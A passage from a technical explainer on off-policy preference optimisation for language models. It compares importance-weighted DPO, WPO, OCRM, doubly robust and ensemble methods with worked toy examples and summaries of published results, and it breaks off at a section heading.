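In the four-response example, the drifted policy (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85) has a variance of 2.58. Raising D to 0.95 and shrinking the other three in proportion lowers the variance to 1.54, while the reverse KL rises from 2.16 to 2.66. Differentiating through the weight would therefore reward further drift towards D.

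### Four responses with full and partial coverage

The same drifted policy gives A 0.2 times its probability under the reference, B 0.05 times, C a third and D 17 times. If each response has its own adjustable score, the gradient of the reverse KL with respect to D's score is 0.57. A correctly weighted penalty should therefore have twice that gradient, 1.14, so gradient descent would bring D's score back down.

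The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², measures how many equally weighted pairs the weighted sample is worth. The table gives it as a share of the stored pairs.

| Stored pairs | Weights | Average weight | Effective sample size | Penalty gradient on D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawn from all of π_ref | none | 1 | 100% | 0.47 |
| drawn from all of π_ref | uncapped | 1 | 0.5% | 1.14 |
| drawn from all of π_ref | capped at 2.72 | 0.21 | 10% | 0.84 |
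| A and B only | capped or uncapped | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

With pairs from the whole reference policy, the weights recover the KL gradient, but 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of only about 48. About 25 of the pairs contain D twice. Each of these has a weight of 17², or 289, and together they account for 72 per cent of the total weight. The cap raises the effective sample size twentyfold and keeps about three quarters of the correct gradient.

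The figure of 0.5 per cent is too pessimistic for this gradient. A pair that contains D twice has a margin of zero, so the heaviest pairs contribute nothing to the gradient. The useful pairs compare D with another response, and the variance of the weighted estimate is only about four times that of fresh pairs. With a language model, however, two long responses are almost never identical, so the heaviest pairs usually do contribute to the gradient.

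If the data contain only A and B, every pair has a weight of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Updates shrink to a hundredth of their unweighted size, and the penalty does not constrain D. For the other drifted policy, (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), DPO would still train the policy to widen the margin between A and B. IS-DPO reduces that update to under 2 per cent of its size, but the policy continues to produce D 85 per cent of the time.

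This problem does not show up in the effective sample size, which depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, and here the weights are all equally small.

### How response length affects the weights

An importance weight, like the probability of a response, is a product over tokens, so small changes at each token accumulate. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language models, proves that the average squared weight can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

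Suppose log W is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average of W² is then e^(σ²) times the square of the average of W, so the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−σ²) of the number of pairs. With σ = 2, this fraction is 1.8 per cent. A batch of 64 pairs, the size Nguyen and colleagues used, would have an effective sample size of about one.

Even a small drift can make σ this large. Two responses of 305 tokens each, the average length in UltraFeedback, contain 610 token ratios. If these vary independently, σ reaches 2 when a token's probability typically changes by about 8 per cent. For responses twice as long, the same change per token would reduce the effective sample size to 0.03 per cent.

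A cap limits the damage, but it also discards most of the information in the weights. Suppose log W has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. With a cap of 2.72, about 46 per cent of pairs receive the maximum weight and 32 per cent receive less than 0.01. IS-DPO then works much like a filter that keeps pairs whose combined probability has risen and drops the rest.

Other ways of making the weights less extreme also have drawbacks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. With σ = 2 and η = ½, the effective sample size rises from 1.8 to 37 per cent. But the weighted average then estimates an expectation under a distribution between π_ref and π_θ, so the proof above no longer applies.

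Some reinforcement-learning methods use the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. *VESPO* (2026) criticises this for a bias that depends on length. If the policy has made every token 1 per cent more likely, a 100-token response should have a weight of 2.7 and a 500-token response a weight of 145, but the geometric mean gives both a weight of 1.01.

Researchers disagree about how much variance is tolerable. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) drops the importance weights when training a model to imitate its own revised answers, on the grounds that a mild bias does less harm than the variance. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports strong results from weighting whole stored responses during supervised fine-tuning. Neither paper studies preference training, and in both settings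 the outcome depends on how far the policy is from the source of the data.

### The summarisation experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested IS-DPO on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries used in several of the earlier studies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model, to serve as the reference. They treated a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth, using it to label the training pairs and to score the trained policies against the preferred summaries. This reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2 per cent of the time.

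They trained for two passes through the data with β set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The other methods were DPO, RPO (DPO with a supervised loss), DPO with a length penalty, and χPO, which adds a stronger divergence to the KL penalty.

At β = 0.01, all methods except χPO and IS-DPO over-optimised. Their win rates peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data, then fell as the KL grew. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL. It stopped moving away from the reference at a reverse KL of about 30 nats (√KL of about 5.5).

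At β = 0.1 the pattern reversed, and IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods did. Averaged over three random seeds, it had the highest win rate at each strength of regularisation tested.

(The formula they give for estimating the KL contains π_θ/π_ref − 1 where the standard estimator has π_ref/π_θ − 1. At a KL of 30 nats, the printed version would produce numbers in the trillions, so the error is probably only in the text.)

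The researchers also varied the cap, ε. A cap of about 2.7 (log ε = 1) gave the highest win rate, around 92 per cent, and also the highest KL. Lower caps kept the policy closer to the reference but produced worse summaries. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a higher cap follows the on-policy objective more closely until a few heavily weighted pairs begin to dominate.

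### The dialogue and instruction-following results

For chatbot responses, they trained on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback for one pass with β = 0.05. They used a reward model and GPT-4 to compare the Anthropic-HH models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. They tested the UltraFeedback models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10.

| Method | Anthropic-HH, reward model (%) | Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
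|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO by about three points with both judges on Anthropic-HH. The margins of error describe variation between three training seeds. GPT-4 judged each model on 256 prompts. The choice of prompts adds a standard error of nearly three points to a single win rate, though using the same prompts for every method would cancel part of that error when comparing them.

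IS-DPO improves only slightly on DPO in the other two tests. It gains half a percentage point on AlpacaEval 2.0, or about four of the 805 prompts, and χPO scored higher than IS-DPO there. It gains 0.05 points on MT-Bench. The evidence for IS-DPO therefore comes mainly from the TL;DR runs with weak regularisation, where drift was the main problem.

These datasets also violate the weights' assumption that the responses were sampled from π_ref. Seventeen other models generated the UltraFeedback responses, so π_ref is the wrong denominator for those responses' weights. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on the preferred Anthropic-HH responses, which reduces the mismatch on that dataset but does not remove it.

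### Early stopping or a restored penalty

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are biased when the policy produces responses outside the reference's support, but they consider this bias helpful. IS-DPO updates the policy only on responses that both the policy and the reference can produce, so it stops before DPO would start extrapolating. In their runs, the average ratio π_θ/π_ref fell during training, which they interpret as an automatic form of early stopping that needs no evaluation data.

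Their formula for this case leaves out the factor that shrinks the gradient towards zero as the policy moves off the reference's support. It describes IS-DPO as training on pairs from the policy restricted to that support, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one, but the weighted loss does not rescale them. If only 10 per cent of the policy's probability remains on the support, the weighted gradient has the same direction as the rescaled one but only 0.1², or 1 per cent, of its size.

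This suggests a less favourable interpretation, in which the weights slow training but do not restore the penalty. In the four-response example, a working KL penalty would lower D's probability. With only A and B stored, IS-DPO leaves that probability unchanged, and its smaller steps also make it harder for later training to correct the policy.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, provide a way to judge which interpretation fits the TL;DR runs. They proved that accurate importance sampling needs roughly e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one, provided the log-ratio of the two distributions stays close to its average. At 30 nats, this is about 10¹³ responses. The divergence doubles for pairs, which raises the requirement to about 10²⁶ pairs. UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs would be enough only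 up to about 6 nats per response.

Their proof also predicts the falling average ratio that Nguyen and colleagues observed. If π_ref generated the pairs and its support covers the policy's, the weights have an expected value of exactly 1. With far fewer than e^KL samples, however, their average in the data is almost always close to zero, because the rare responses with huge weights do not appear. We would therefore expect the average ratio to fall as the policy moves far from its data, even if the supports match. The weights may have given an accurate estimate of the on-policy penalty early in the TL;DR runs, but they cannot have done so by the end.

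The cap experiment also favours the brake explanation, because the KL rose when the cap was raised. A higher cap brings the weights closer to their exact values, so if they worked by restoring the penalty, one might expect the KL to fall. This evidence is only suggestive, because a higher cap strengthens the preference term as well as the penalty.

At β = 0.1, however, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO, which uniformly smaller steps alone would not produce. Which pairs receive weight probably matters too. IS-DPO drops pairs whose responses have both become unlikely, while DPO continues to train on them, and this filtering could account for the result.

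Nguyen and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient size. If all the weights shrink slowly together, AdamW partly cancels the effect.

Smaller steps can still be useful in their own right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on responses written by an older copy of the model. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with responses ten updates out of date, the effective sample size collapsed first, then the KL between the two copies jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. Capping the weights at 8 delayed this failure longer than the other caps and filters they tried, but did not prevent it.

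Their remedy takes the effective sample size as a share of the batch, divides it by the same share in on-policy training, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. It also subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce variance. On a multi-turn tool-use task, this matched the accuracy of fully up-to-date training and cut training time by a factor of 2.5. These experiments used no KL penalty, so carefully chosen step sizes can evidently stabilise training without one. However, this rule would not slow training on pairs of A and B, because their importance weights are all equal.

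An ablation could separate the two explanations for IS-DPO. It would compare three versions with the same data and optimiser:

- IS-DPO with its usual weights
- DPO with every loss in a batch multiplied by the batch's average weight, which keeps the brake but not the choice of pairs
- IS-DPO with each weight divided by the batch's average weight, which keeps the choice of pairs but not the brake

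IS-DPO's gain comes from smaller steps if the version that only shrinks the steps matches its win rate at the same reverse KL, and from giving some pairs more weight than others if the version with rescaled weights does. The comparison should also include the best early checkpoint of ordinary DPO, since developers can already stop training early by hand.

A researcher could test whether the weights restore the penalty by starting IS-DPO from a policy that DPO has already moved too far from the reference policy. If β is large enough, a restored penalty should lower the reverse KL, whereas weights that only slow further drift would leave it roughly unchanged.

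### Using weights in practice

IS-DPO works best when the reference policy generated the pairs and the policy being trained stays fairly close to the reference.

1. Check who wrote the responses. If other models did, the denominator of the weight has to change, or the developer needs a different scheme such as WPO's, which the next section covers.
2. Compute log W as the sum of the two log-ratios, stop the gradient through it, and cap W. Nguyen and colleagues' best value of about 2.7 is a reasonable start, but responses of another length may need a different cap.
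3. Record the average uncapped weight, the effective sample size, the share of pairs at the cap and the share with weights below 0.01. Single batches are too noisy, so these figures should cover a few thousand pairs, including some that the policy has not trained on.
4. Keep measuring quality and the reverse KL on fresh responses, as for ordinary DPO.

The average weight and the effective sample size must be interpreted together. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend checking whether the weights average 1, as they should under full coverage. *Advantage Matching* (2026) likewise treats an average other than 1 as evidence that the learning policy and the sampling policy differ.

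If the average weight is near 1 and the effective sample size is large, the weights are probably working as intended. If the average is near 1 but the effective sample size is small, a few pairs dominate, and a lower cap on the weights or larger batches may help. If the average is close to zero, the policy has moved away from the stored responses, even if the effective sample size is large. An average well above 1 on the training pairs but not on held-out pairs suggests the policy is memorising the stored responses.

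When the average weight has collapsed, dividing each weight by it restores the size of the updates. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend this kind of normalisation for estimating losses, where it prevents a policy from gaining by avoiding the data. In IS-DPO, however, it would also stop small weights from slowing training. If every pair has a weight of 0.01, normalisation resets them all to 1, and training continues exactly as in DPO. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the normalised estimate needs about as many samples as the ordinary one, so normalisation does not compensate for missing responses either.

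If the weights have collapsed and the reverse KL on fresh responses is still acceptable, the developer can stop training. If the reverse KL is high and quality has fallen, continuing IS-DPO is unlikely to repair the policy. It is better to restart from an earlier checkpoint, using a larger β or new responses from the current policy.

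## Choosing weights when other models wrote the responses

IS-DPO divides by π_ref because Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the reference policy generated the stored pairs. If another source generated them, the denominator must be the response's probability under that source. The margin ρ still uses π_ref, since that is the model the trained policy should stay close to. Developers often cannot compute the probability under the source. For example, GPT-4 and Bard generated part of UltraFeedback, and their weights are not public.

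### What a wrong denominator does

Take responses A and B from the first section again. The trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference gives them 0.5 each, and the reverse KL is 0.37. Now suppose another model wrote the data, producing A 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. The correct weights are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for A and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for B, and the weighted average of the log-ratios is

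0.2·4.5·0.588 + 0.8·0.125·(−1.609) = 0.37.

With π_ref in the denominator, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the average is

0.2·1.8·0.588 + 0.8·0.2·(−1.609) = −0.05,

which is impossible for a KL divergence. If the source had favoured A by 80 to 20 instead, the same weights would give 0.78, more than twice the true value.

More data would not help, because these weights average over the wrong distribution, one proportional to μ·π_θ/π_ref. When the source writes B 80 per cent of the time, that distribution gives A a probability of 0.69 and B 0.31, instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing the weights by their average does not change the distribution.

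The mistake can't be detected at the start of training, because every IS-DPO weight is then 1, regardless of which model wrote the responses. A check that the weights average 1 will therefore pass.

The error can be enormous for long responses. If the source typically gives each token 10 per cent more probability than π_ref does, the weight of a 305-token response is too large by a factor of about four trillion.

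### Weights from the trained policy alone

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids the denominator with a thought experiment. If we repeatedly drew a prompt from the dataset, sampled two responses from the current policy, and kept the pair only if the dataset contained it with a label, each stored pair would turn up in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x)·π_θ(y_l|x). Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies the pair's DPO loss by this product and stops gradients from flowing through the product.

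*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this importance weight is correct only if the source distribution is uniform, since only then is the missing denominator constant. The thought experiment counts every pair in the dataset once, but the source determines which pairs are in the dataset. Suppose the policy answers formally half the time and casually the other half, with every phrasing equally likely. If the source wrote nine formal answers for each casual one, weights based on π_θ alone put nine tenths of the total weight on formal answers. Dividing by the source's probabilities would restore the even split. The paper acknowledges that the uniform assumption may be reasonable when the source is unavailable.

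Zhou and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the raw product is tiny for long texts and varies wildly between pairs. If two 305-token responses have geometric means of 0.5 and 0.4, their raw probabilities differ by a factor of about 10²⁹, but the normalised weights differ by a factor of only 1.25. WPO therefore favours some pairs only mildly, and its weights are far from the proportions in the thought experiment.

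Another problem with normalised weights is that they depend on how confident the policy is. When a prompt has many reasonable continuations, even the policy's own responses get low weights. To bring the weights of all the policy's own responses near 1, Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of calibrating the token probabilities. "Greedy alignment" divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at that position. "Sampled alignment" divides it by the average probability of a token drawn from the policy at that position, which is Σπ_θ(v)² summed over the vocabulary.

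Suppose the policy chooses among three tokens at every position. On one prompt it is unsure, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and on another it is confident, with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The table gives the typical weight of a long response sampled from the policy itself.

| Weight | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised only | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Greedy alignment | 0.71 | 0.91 |
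| Sampled alignment | 0.94 | 0.93 |

By default, WPO uses sampled alignment, which nearly removes the difference between the prompts. The denominator in sampled alignment still comes from the current policy, so it does not correct for which model wrote the responses.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over five random seeds. Compared with DPO, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Mistral model reached 22.0 per cent without weight alignment and 23.0 per cent with greedy alignment. Applying the weights to IPO raised its score from 25.0 to 29.4 per cent.

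Over five passes through the data, DPO's win rate fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady. This suggests that WPO over-optimises less, though win rates alone cannot show whether the policy stayed closer to the reference. The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 75.8 per cent before preference training to 74.7 with DPO and 72.0 with WPO.

Weighting each pair by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting it by both responses. Weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. One possible explanation is that lowering the probability of a response the policy would never write achieves little directly, but still disturbs the probabilities of other responses through the model's shared parameters.

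### Retraining the reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes OCRM, which applies importance weights to the reward model. The reward model learns from the fine-tuned model's responses, then scores responses from a policy that moves further from that model during training. With enough data, a reward model that could represent the true reward everywhere would be accurate on both sets of responses. A more limited one has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on which responses it must score.

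OCRM trains in rounds. In the experiments, each round after the first had four steps:

1. Compute π_θ/μ for both responses in every stored pair and multiply the two ratios.
2. Retrain the reward model on the same labels, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the optimiser and the network that predicts future rewards.
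4. Train the policy with PPO on another 100,000 responses.

If the weights are bounded, the retrained reward model provably approaches the best available one for the current policy as the dataset grows. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO stalled.

In the language-model experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives percentage win rates against reference responses.

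| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 (GRPO) | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

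The researchers write that WPO consistently improved on DPO despite its incorrect weights. But in the table, WPO beats DPO in only three of the six settings, and only the Pythia 1B summarisation experiment was run with more than one random seed. They also tested WPO without weight alignment, the weakest version in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

OCRM is ahead in all six, but importance weighting probably contributed little because the reward model trained on almost unweighted data. To limit variance, the researchers mixed some of the policy's probability into the denominator and raised the resulting ratio to the power of 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90.

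An ablation on Pythia 1B also supports this. PPO alone won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, and moving the KL reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent after two rounds and 71.7 per cent after three. No run retrained the reward model with all weights equal to 1, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the weights. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0 to 74.4 per cent, with no clear trend.

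Moving the reference also means that the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but no longer limits its total distance from the original model. Simply lowering β in PPO also helped, though less than OCRM.

The extra reward-model training raised the total time from 549 to 653 minutes for the smallest model. The method requires the source's probability for every stored response, so it does not solve the problem with UltraFeedback.

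### Combining weights with a preference model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, allow for an imperfect estimate of the source by adding a second source of information. They estimate the probability that a response from policy π beats one from the source of the data. A preference model ĝ(y, y′), which predicts how often y beats y′, can supply an answer by comparing fresh responses from π with the stored ones. Importance weights can supply another from the recorded verdicts. Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) combines them. For a stored pair (y₁, y₂), with Z = 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, its estimate is

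½[ĝ(π, y₁) + ĝ(π, y₂)] + ½[w(y₁) − w(y₂)]·(Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)).

Here ĝ(π, y) is the average prediction for fresh responses from π against y, and w = π/μ̂, where μ̂ is an estimate of the source distribution.

The estimate is unbiased if either the preference model or μ̂ is correct. If the preference model is correct, Z − ĝ averages zero for every pair, so wrong weights introduce no bias. If μ̂ is correct, the weighted differences between verdicts and predictions cancel the preference model's error on average.

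Suppose raters prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, and the source again writes A 20 per cent of the time. The policy that writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 then beats the source with probability 0.71. A preference model that always predicts ½ gives an estimate of 0.50 on its own, but adding the correction with the right weights raises it to 0.71. A correct preference model also gives 0.71, even if the weights wrongly have π_ref in the denominator. If the model always predicts ½ and the weights also use π_ref, the estimate is 0.58.

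The guarantee holds only if the ratio of π to μ is bounded. If the source never generates a response, only the preference model can evaluate it.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews written by a 7-billion-parameter model, for which they knew the true source and preferences. To see how errors affected it, they deliberately used a preference model that produced random numbers, the model before fine-tuning as the source, or both. With 3,000 pairs, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.02 when both were right, 0.13 when only the preference model was wrong, 0.09 when only the source was wrong and 0.21 when both were wrong.

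With the wrong preference model, the error was 0.14 at 1,000 pairs and had barely fallen since, although in theory it should shrink to zero. A likely reason is the bias from capping the weights at 100 in this test.

To train a policy, DRPO maximises this estimate minus a reverse KL penalty. Both terms use two or three fresh responses per prompt, so DRPO takes about as much compute as PPO and does not have DPO's underdetermined penalty. The researchers clipped the ratio for each stored response to between 0.04 and 2.5, which weakens the guarantee when the preference model is wrong.

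DRPO beat PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants at summarising Reddit posts. The reference model in this test was trained on a filtered subset of the data, so it did not match the source of the responses. DRPO's win rates against the variants ranged from 57.5 per cent against ORPO, which uses no reference model, to 98.5 per cent against IPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and was told to favour shorter ones.

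On Anthropic-HH, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model was about level with DPO and won 57 per cent of comparisons with PPO. With a more general preference model, it beat both. PPO is the fairer comparison, since DPO had neither fresh responses nor a separate preference model.

### An ensemble that needs no denominator

PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) does not estimate the source. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divide the pairs into L disjoint subsets and train a separate policy on each. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters, so the ensemble needs little extra memory. Each policy minimises the average of −log σ(βρ + λ) on its subset. The small positive constant λ makes the policy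 fit a smaller reward gap to the same preferences.

PEPO then generates responses from

π_out(y|x) ∝ min_ℓ π_ℓ(y|x)·e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

where ζ_ℓ(x) is member ℓ's average log-ratio on the other subsets' responses to the prompt. Subtracting it removes the common factor that a pairwise loss leaves free. A response can then have a high probability only if every member supports it.

In the four-response example, suppose one member has drifted to D, with probabilities (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.85), and another to C, with (0.08, 0.02, 0.85, 0.05). Their ζ values on A and B are equal and cancel. The minimum is (0.08, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05), which rescales to (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25). The reverse KL is 0.39 nats, compared with 2.16 and 1.29 for the two members, and A is still four times as likely as B. But the minimum would not have helped if both members had drifted to D, which is a real risk because they start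 from the same model and may generalise in the same way.

PEPO cannot compute the rescaled probabilities for whole responses, because that requires summing over every possible text. It can still sample from them exactly by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, it would accept one draw in five. When ζ is negative, the paper's acceptance rule can give values above 1, but multiplying by the proposing member's e^ζ corrects this.

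Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the "tabular" case, in which the policy has a separate entry for every prompt and response. With probability at least 1 − δ, PEPO's KL-regularised objective falls short of any chosen policy π* by at most about

√(C*·e^R·|X|·|A|²·log(1/δ)/N),

ignoring logarithmic factors. R is the largest possible reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and N is the number of pairs. The coverage term C* is the average over prompts of Σ_y π*(y|x)²/μ(y|x). It depends only on how well the data cover π*, whereas the guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy. With the four-response reference as the source, C* is 2.5 for a policy that always writes A and 20 for one that always writes D.

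The proof uses a pessimistic ensemble. If A beat B in three of the four comparisons in a member's training data, that member estimates A's chance of winning as 3/(4 + 2) = 0.5 instead of 0.75. The lowest estimate in a large enough ensemble is very likely to be below the true value.

"Large enough" means at least 3.5·ln(|X||A|²/δ) members. Even one prompt with four responses requires 21 members for 95 per cent confidence. With the 10^1374 possible texts of UltraFeedback's average length, the requirement exceeds 22,000, and the size of |A| also makes the error bound useless. The experiments used two to four members and a constant λ of 0.1, so the theorem does not cover them, although it motivates the method.

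A small simulation shows why the unknown source matters. The source chose the best of three actions 93 per cent of the time, while the reference chose it 0.025 per cent of the time. χPO's pessimism relies on π_ref to indicate which actions the data cover, so χPO rejected the best action as too uncertain. PEPO found the best action because the data covered it well and PEPO's members therefore agreed about it.

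Barla and colleagues also trained language models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes and then fell markedly. With a large enough ensemble (three members for the Llama model, two for the 7-billion-parameter models), PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table gives each method's best win rate, in per cent.

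| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

They report that PEPO also improved on DPO for Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters. All runs used a single random seed.

These results come from a shortcut that takes the minimum separately at each token, because exact sampling by rejection was too slow. Generating and judging the 805 benchmark answers with the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.25 hours on an A100 processor with the shortcut and about 80 hours with rejection sampling. The acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts. With a less pessimistic rule, the members' average probability minus a tenth of their standard deviation, the sampler accepted about 80 per cent of draws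 and took around 4 hours.

Even the shortcut has to run every member for each token. Training all the members takes no more compute than DPO, because each is trained on only its share of the data. Because the ensemble is not a single set of weights, Barla and colleagues recommend PEPO only as the last stage of training.

### How the source changes IPO's target

So far, the source of the responses has affected how well training reaches its target. In IPO it also affects the target itself, because the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(win rate/τ), where the win rate is measured against responses from μ.

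Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time. The reference is uniform and τ is 0.1. If the source writes B 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the win rates of A, B and C against the source are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.29, and the optimal policy writes A 88 per cent of the time. If only the source changes, so that it writes C 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the optimal policy writes B 88 per cent of the time and A about 1 per cent.

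This can happen even when preferences are not circular. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the source can change the gaps between win rates but not their order. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and −2. If C makes up 90 per cent of the data and A and B share the rest, A and B both win nearly every comparison, and IPO's optimum makes A only 1.4 times as likely as B. If C makes up 10 per cent, A becomes 8 times as likely as B. Training with IPO on data from a weak model can therefore produce a policy that barely favours very good answers over good ones.

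DPO's exact optimum does not depend on which models wrote the responses if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data include comparisons of every response. DRPO's optimum depends on those models in the same way as IPO's, because both methods maximise the same win rate.

### Choosing by what is known about the source

If the developer generated the responses with a model whose weights are available, the developer can compute the denominator and IS-DPO can use it in place of π_ref. Saving the log-probabilities at generation time is best, because they also depend on the instructions and sampling settings. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens, so the generating model's ordinary probabilities would be the wrong denominator for those responses.

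If several open models wrote the data, the developer can use each response's probability under the model that wrote it as the denominator of the importance weight. If the records don't show which model wrote each response, the denominator is the average of the models' probabilities for that response, weighted by their shares of the data. Both denominators can be wrong if responses were selected after they were generated. In the version of UltraFeedback that Barla and colleagues used, the preferred response is the highest-scoring of four, and the rejected response is one of the others. A response's chance of appearing in the data then depends on its score as well as on the model that wrote it, so the probability of a pair is no longer the product of the two responses' model probabilities.

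If a closed or unrecorded model wrote the responses, a developer can estimate the source by fine-tuning a model on them. Xu and colleagues did this for Anthropic-HH, using both preferred and rejected responses because a model fitted only to the preferred ones would misjudge the rest. Small errors at each token multiply over a long response, so relying on this estimate alone is risky. DRPO is a safer way to use it if the developer has a reasonable preference model and enough compute to generate responses during training.

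Without that budget, WPO is the option that needs the least compute, adding almost nothing to what DPO requires. However, its weights are a heuristic and its gains have been inconsistent across studies. PEPO has stronger evidence on data from unknown sources, and it suits a final training stage if there is enough compute to run several adapters for every answer. DPO is also a safer base than IPO when the source is unknown, because IPO's target would then be unknown too.

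## Using fresh samples or a stronger divergence

IS-DPO and WPO reweight stored responses, but they cannot add responses that the dataset lacks. If stored data give a poor estimate of the reverse KL, a developer who can generate text during training can estimate it from the policy's own responses instead. If the KL divergence is too weak even when computed exactly, fresh samples do not help and the developer needs a different divergence.

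### DPO with a KL penalty on fresh responses

Song and colleagues based hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) on their coverage analysis. In RLHF, bounded rewards limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference. If DPO were held to the same limit, it would share RLHF's guarantee, which needs only local coverage. Since they do not know the bound on the rewards, they add a penalty λ·KL(π_θ‖π_ref) to the DPO loss and tune λ.

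Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs.
2. Have the current policy write two new responses to each of a batch of prompts. Nobody labels or scores them.
3. Compute each new response's log-ratio under the policy and the reference, and use these to estimate the gradient of the reverse KL.
4. Update the policy on the DPO loss plus λ times the KL.

With ℓ for a response's log-ratio and s for the gradient of its log-probability, two fresh responses give the estimate

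½·(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))·(s(y₁) − s(y₂)).

This estimate is half the gradient of the offline penalty ½ρ², computed on a fresh pair instead of a stored one. On the policy's own responses, the expected gradient of the offline penalty is twice the KL gradient, so the estimate is correct on average. The code has to treat the log-ratios as constants that multiply the log-probabilities. Differentiating the sample average of ℓ would instead give the average of s, which is zero in expectation, so the penalty would have no effect.

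In the four-response example, the DPO loss is the same for all policies with the same ratio of A to B. Any positive λ favours the one with the smallest KL. At a margin of log 4, that policy is (0.61, 0.15, 0.17, 0.06), in which C and D keep their original ratio of 3 to 1. If the policy had drifted to D, most of the fresh responses would be D, and the penalty would push D's probability back down.

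### What HyPO gained and what it cost

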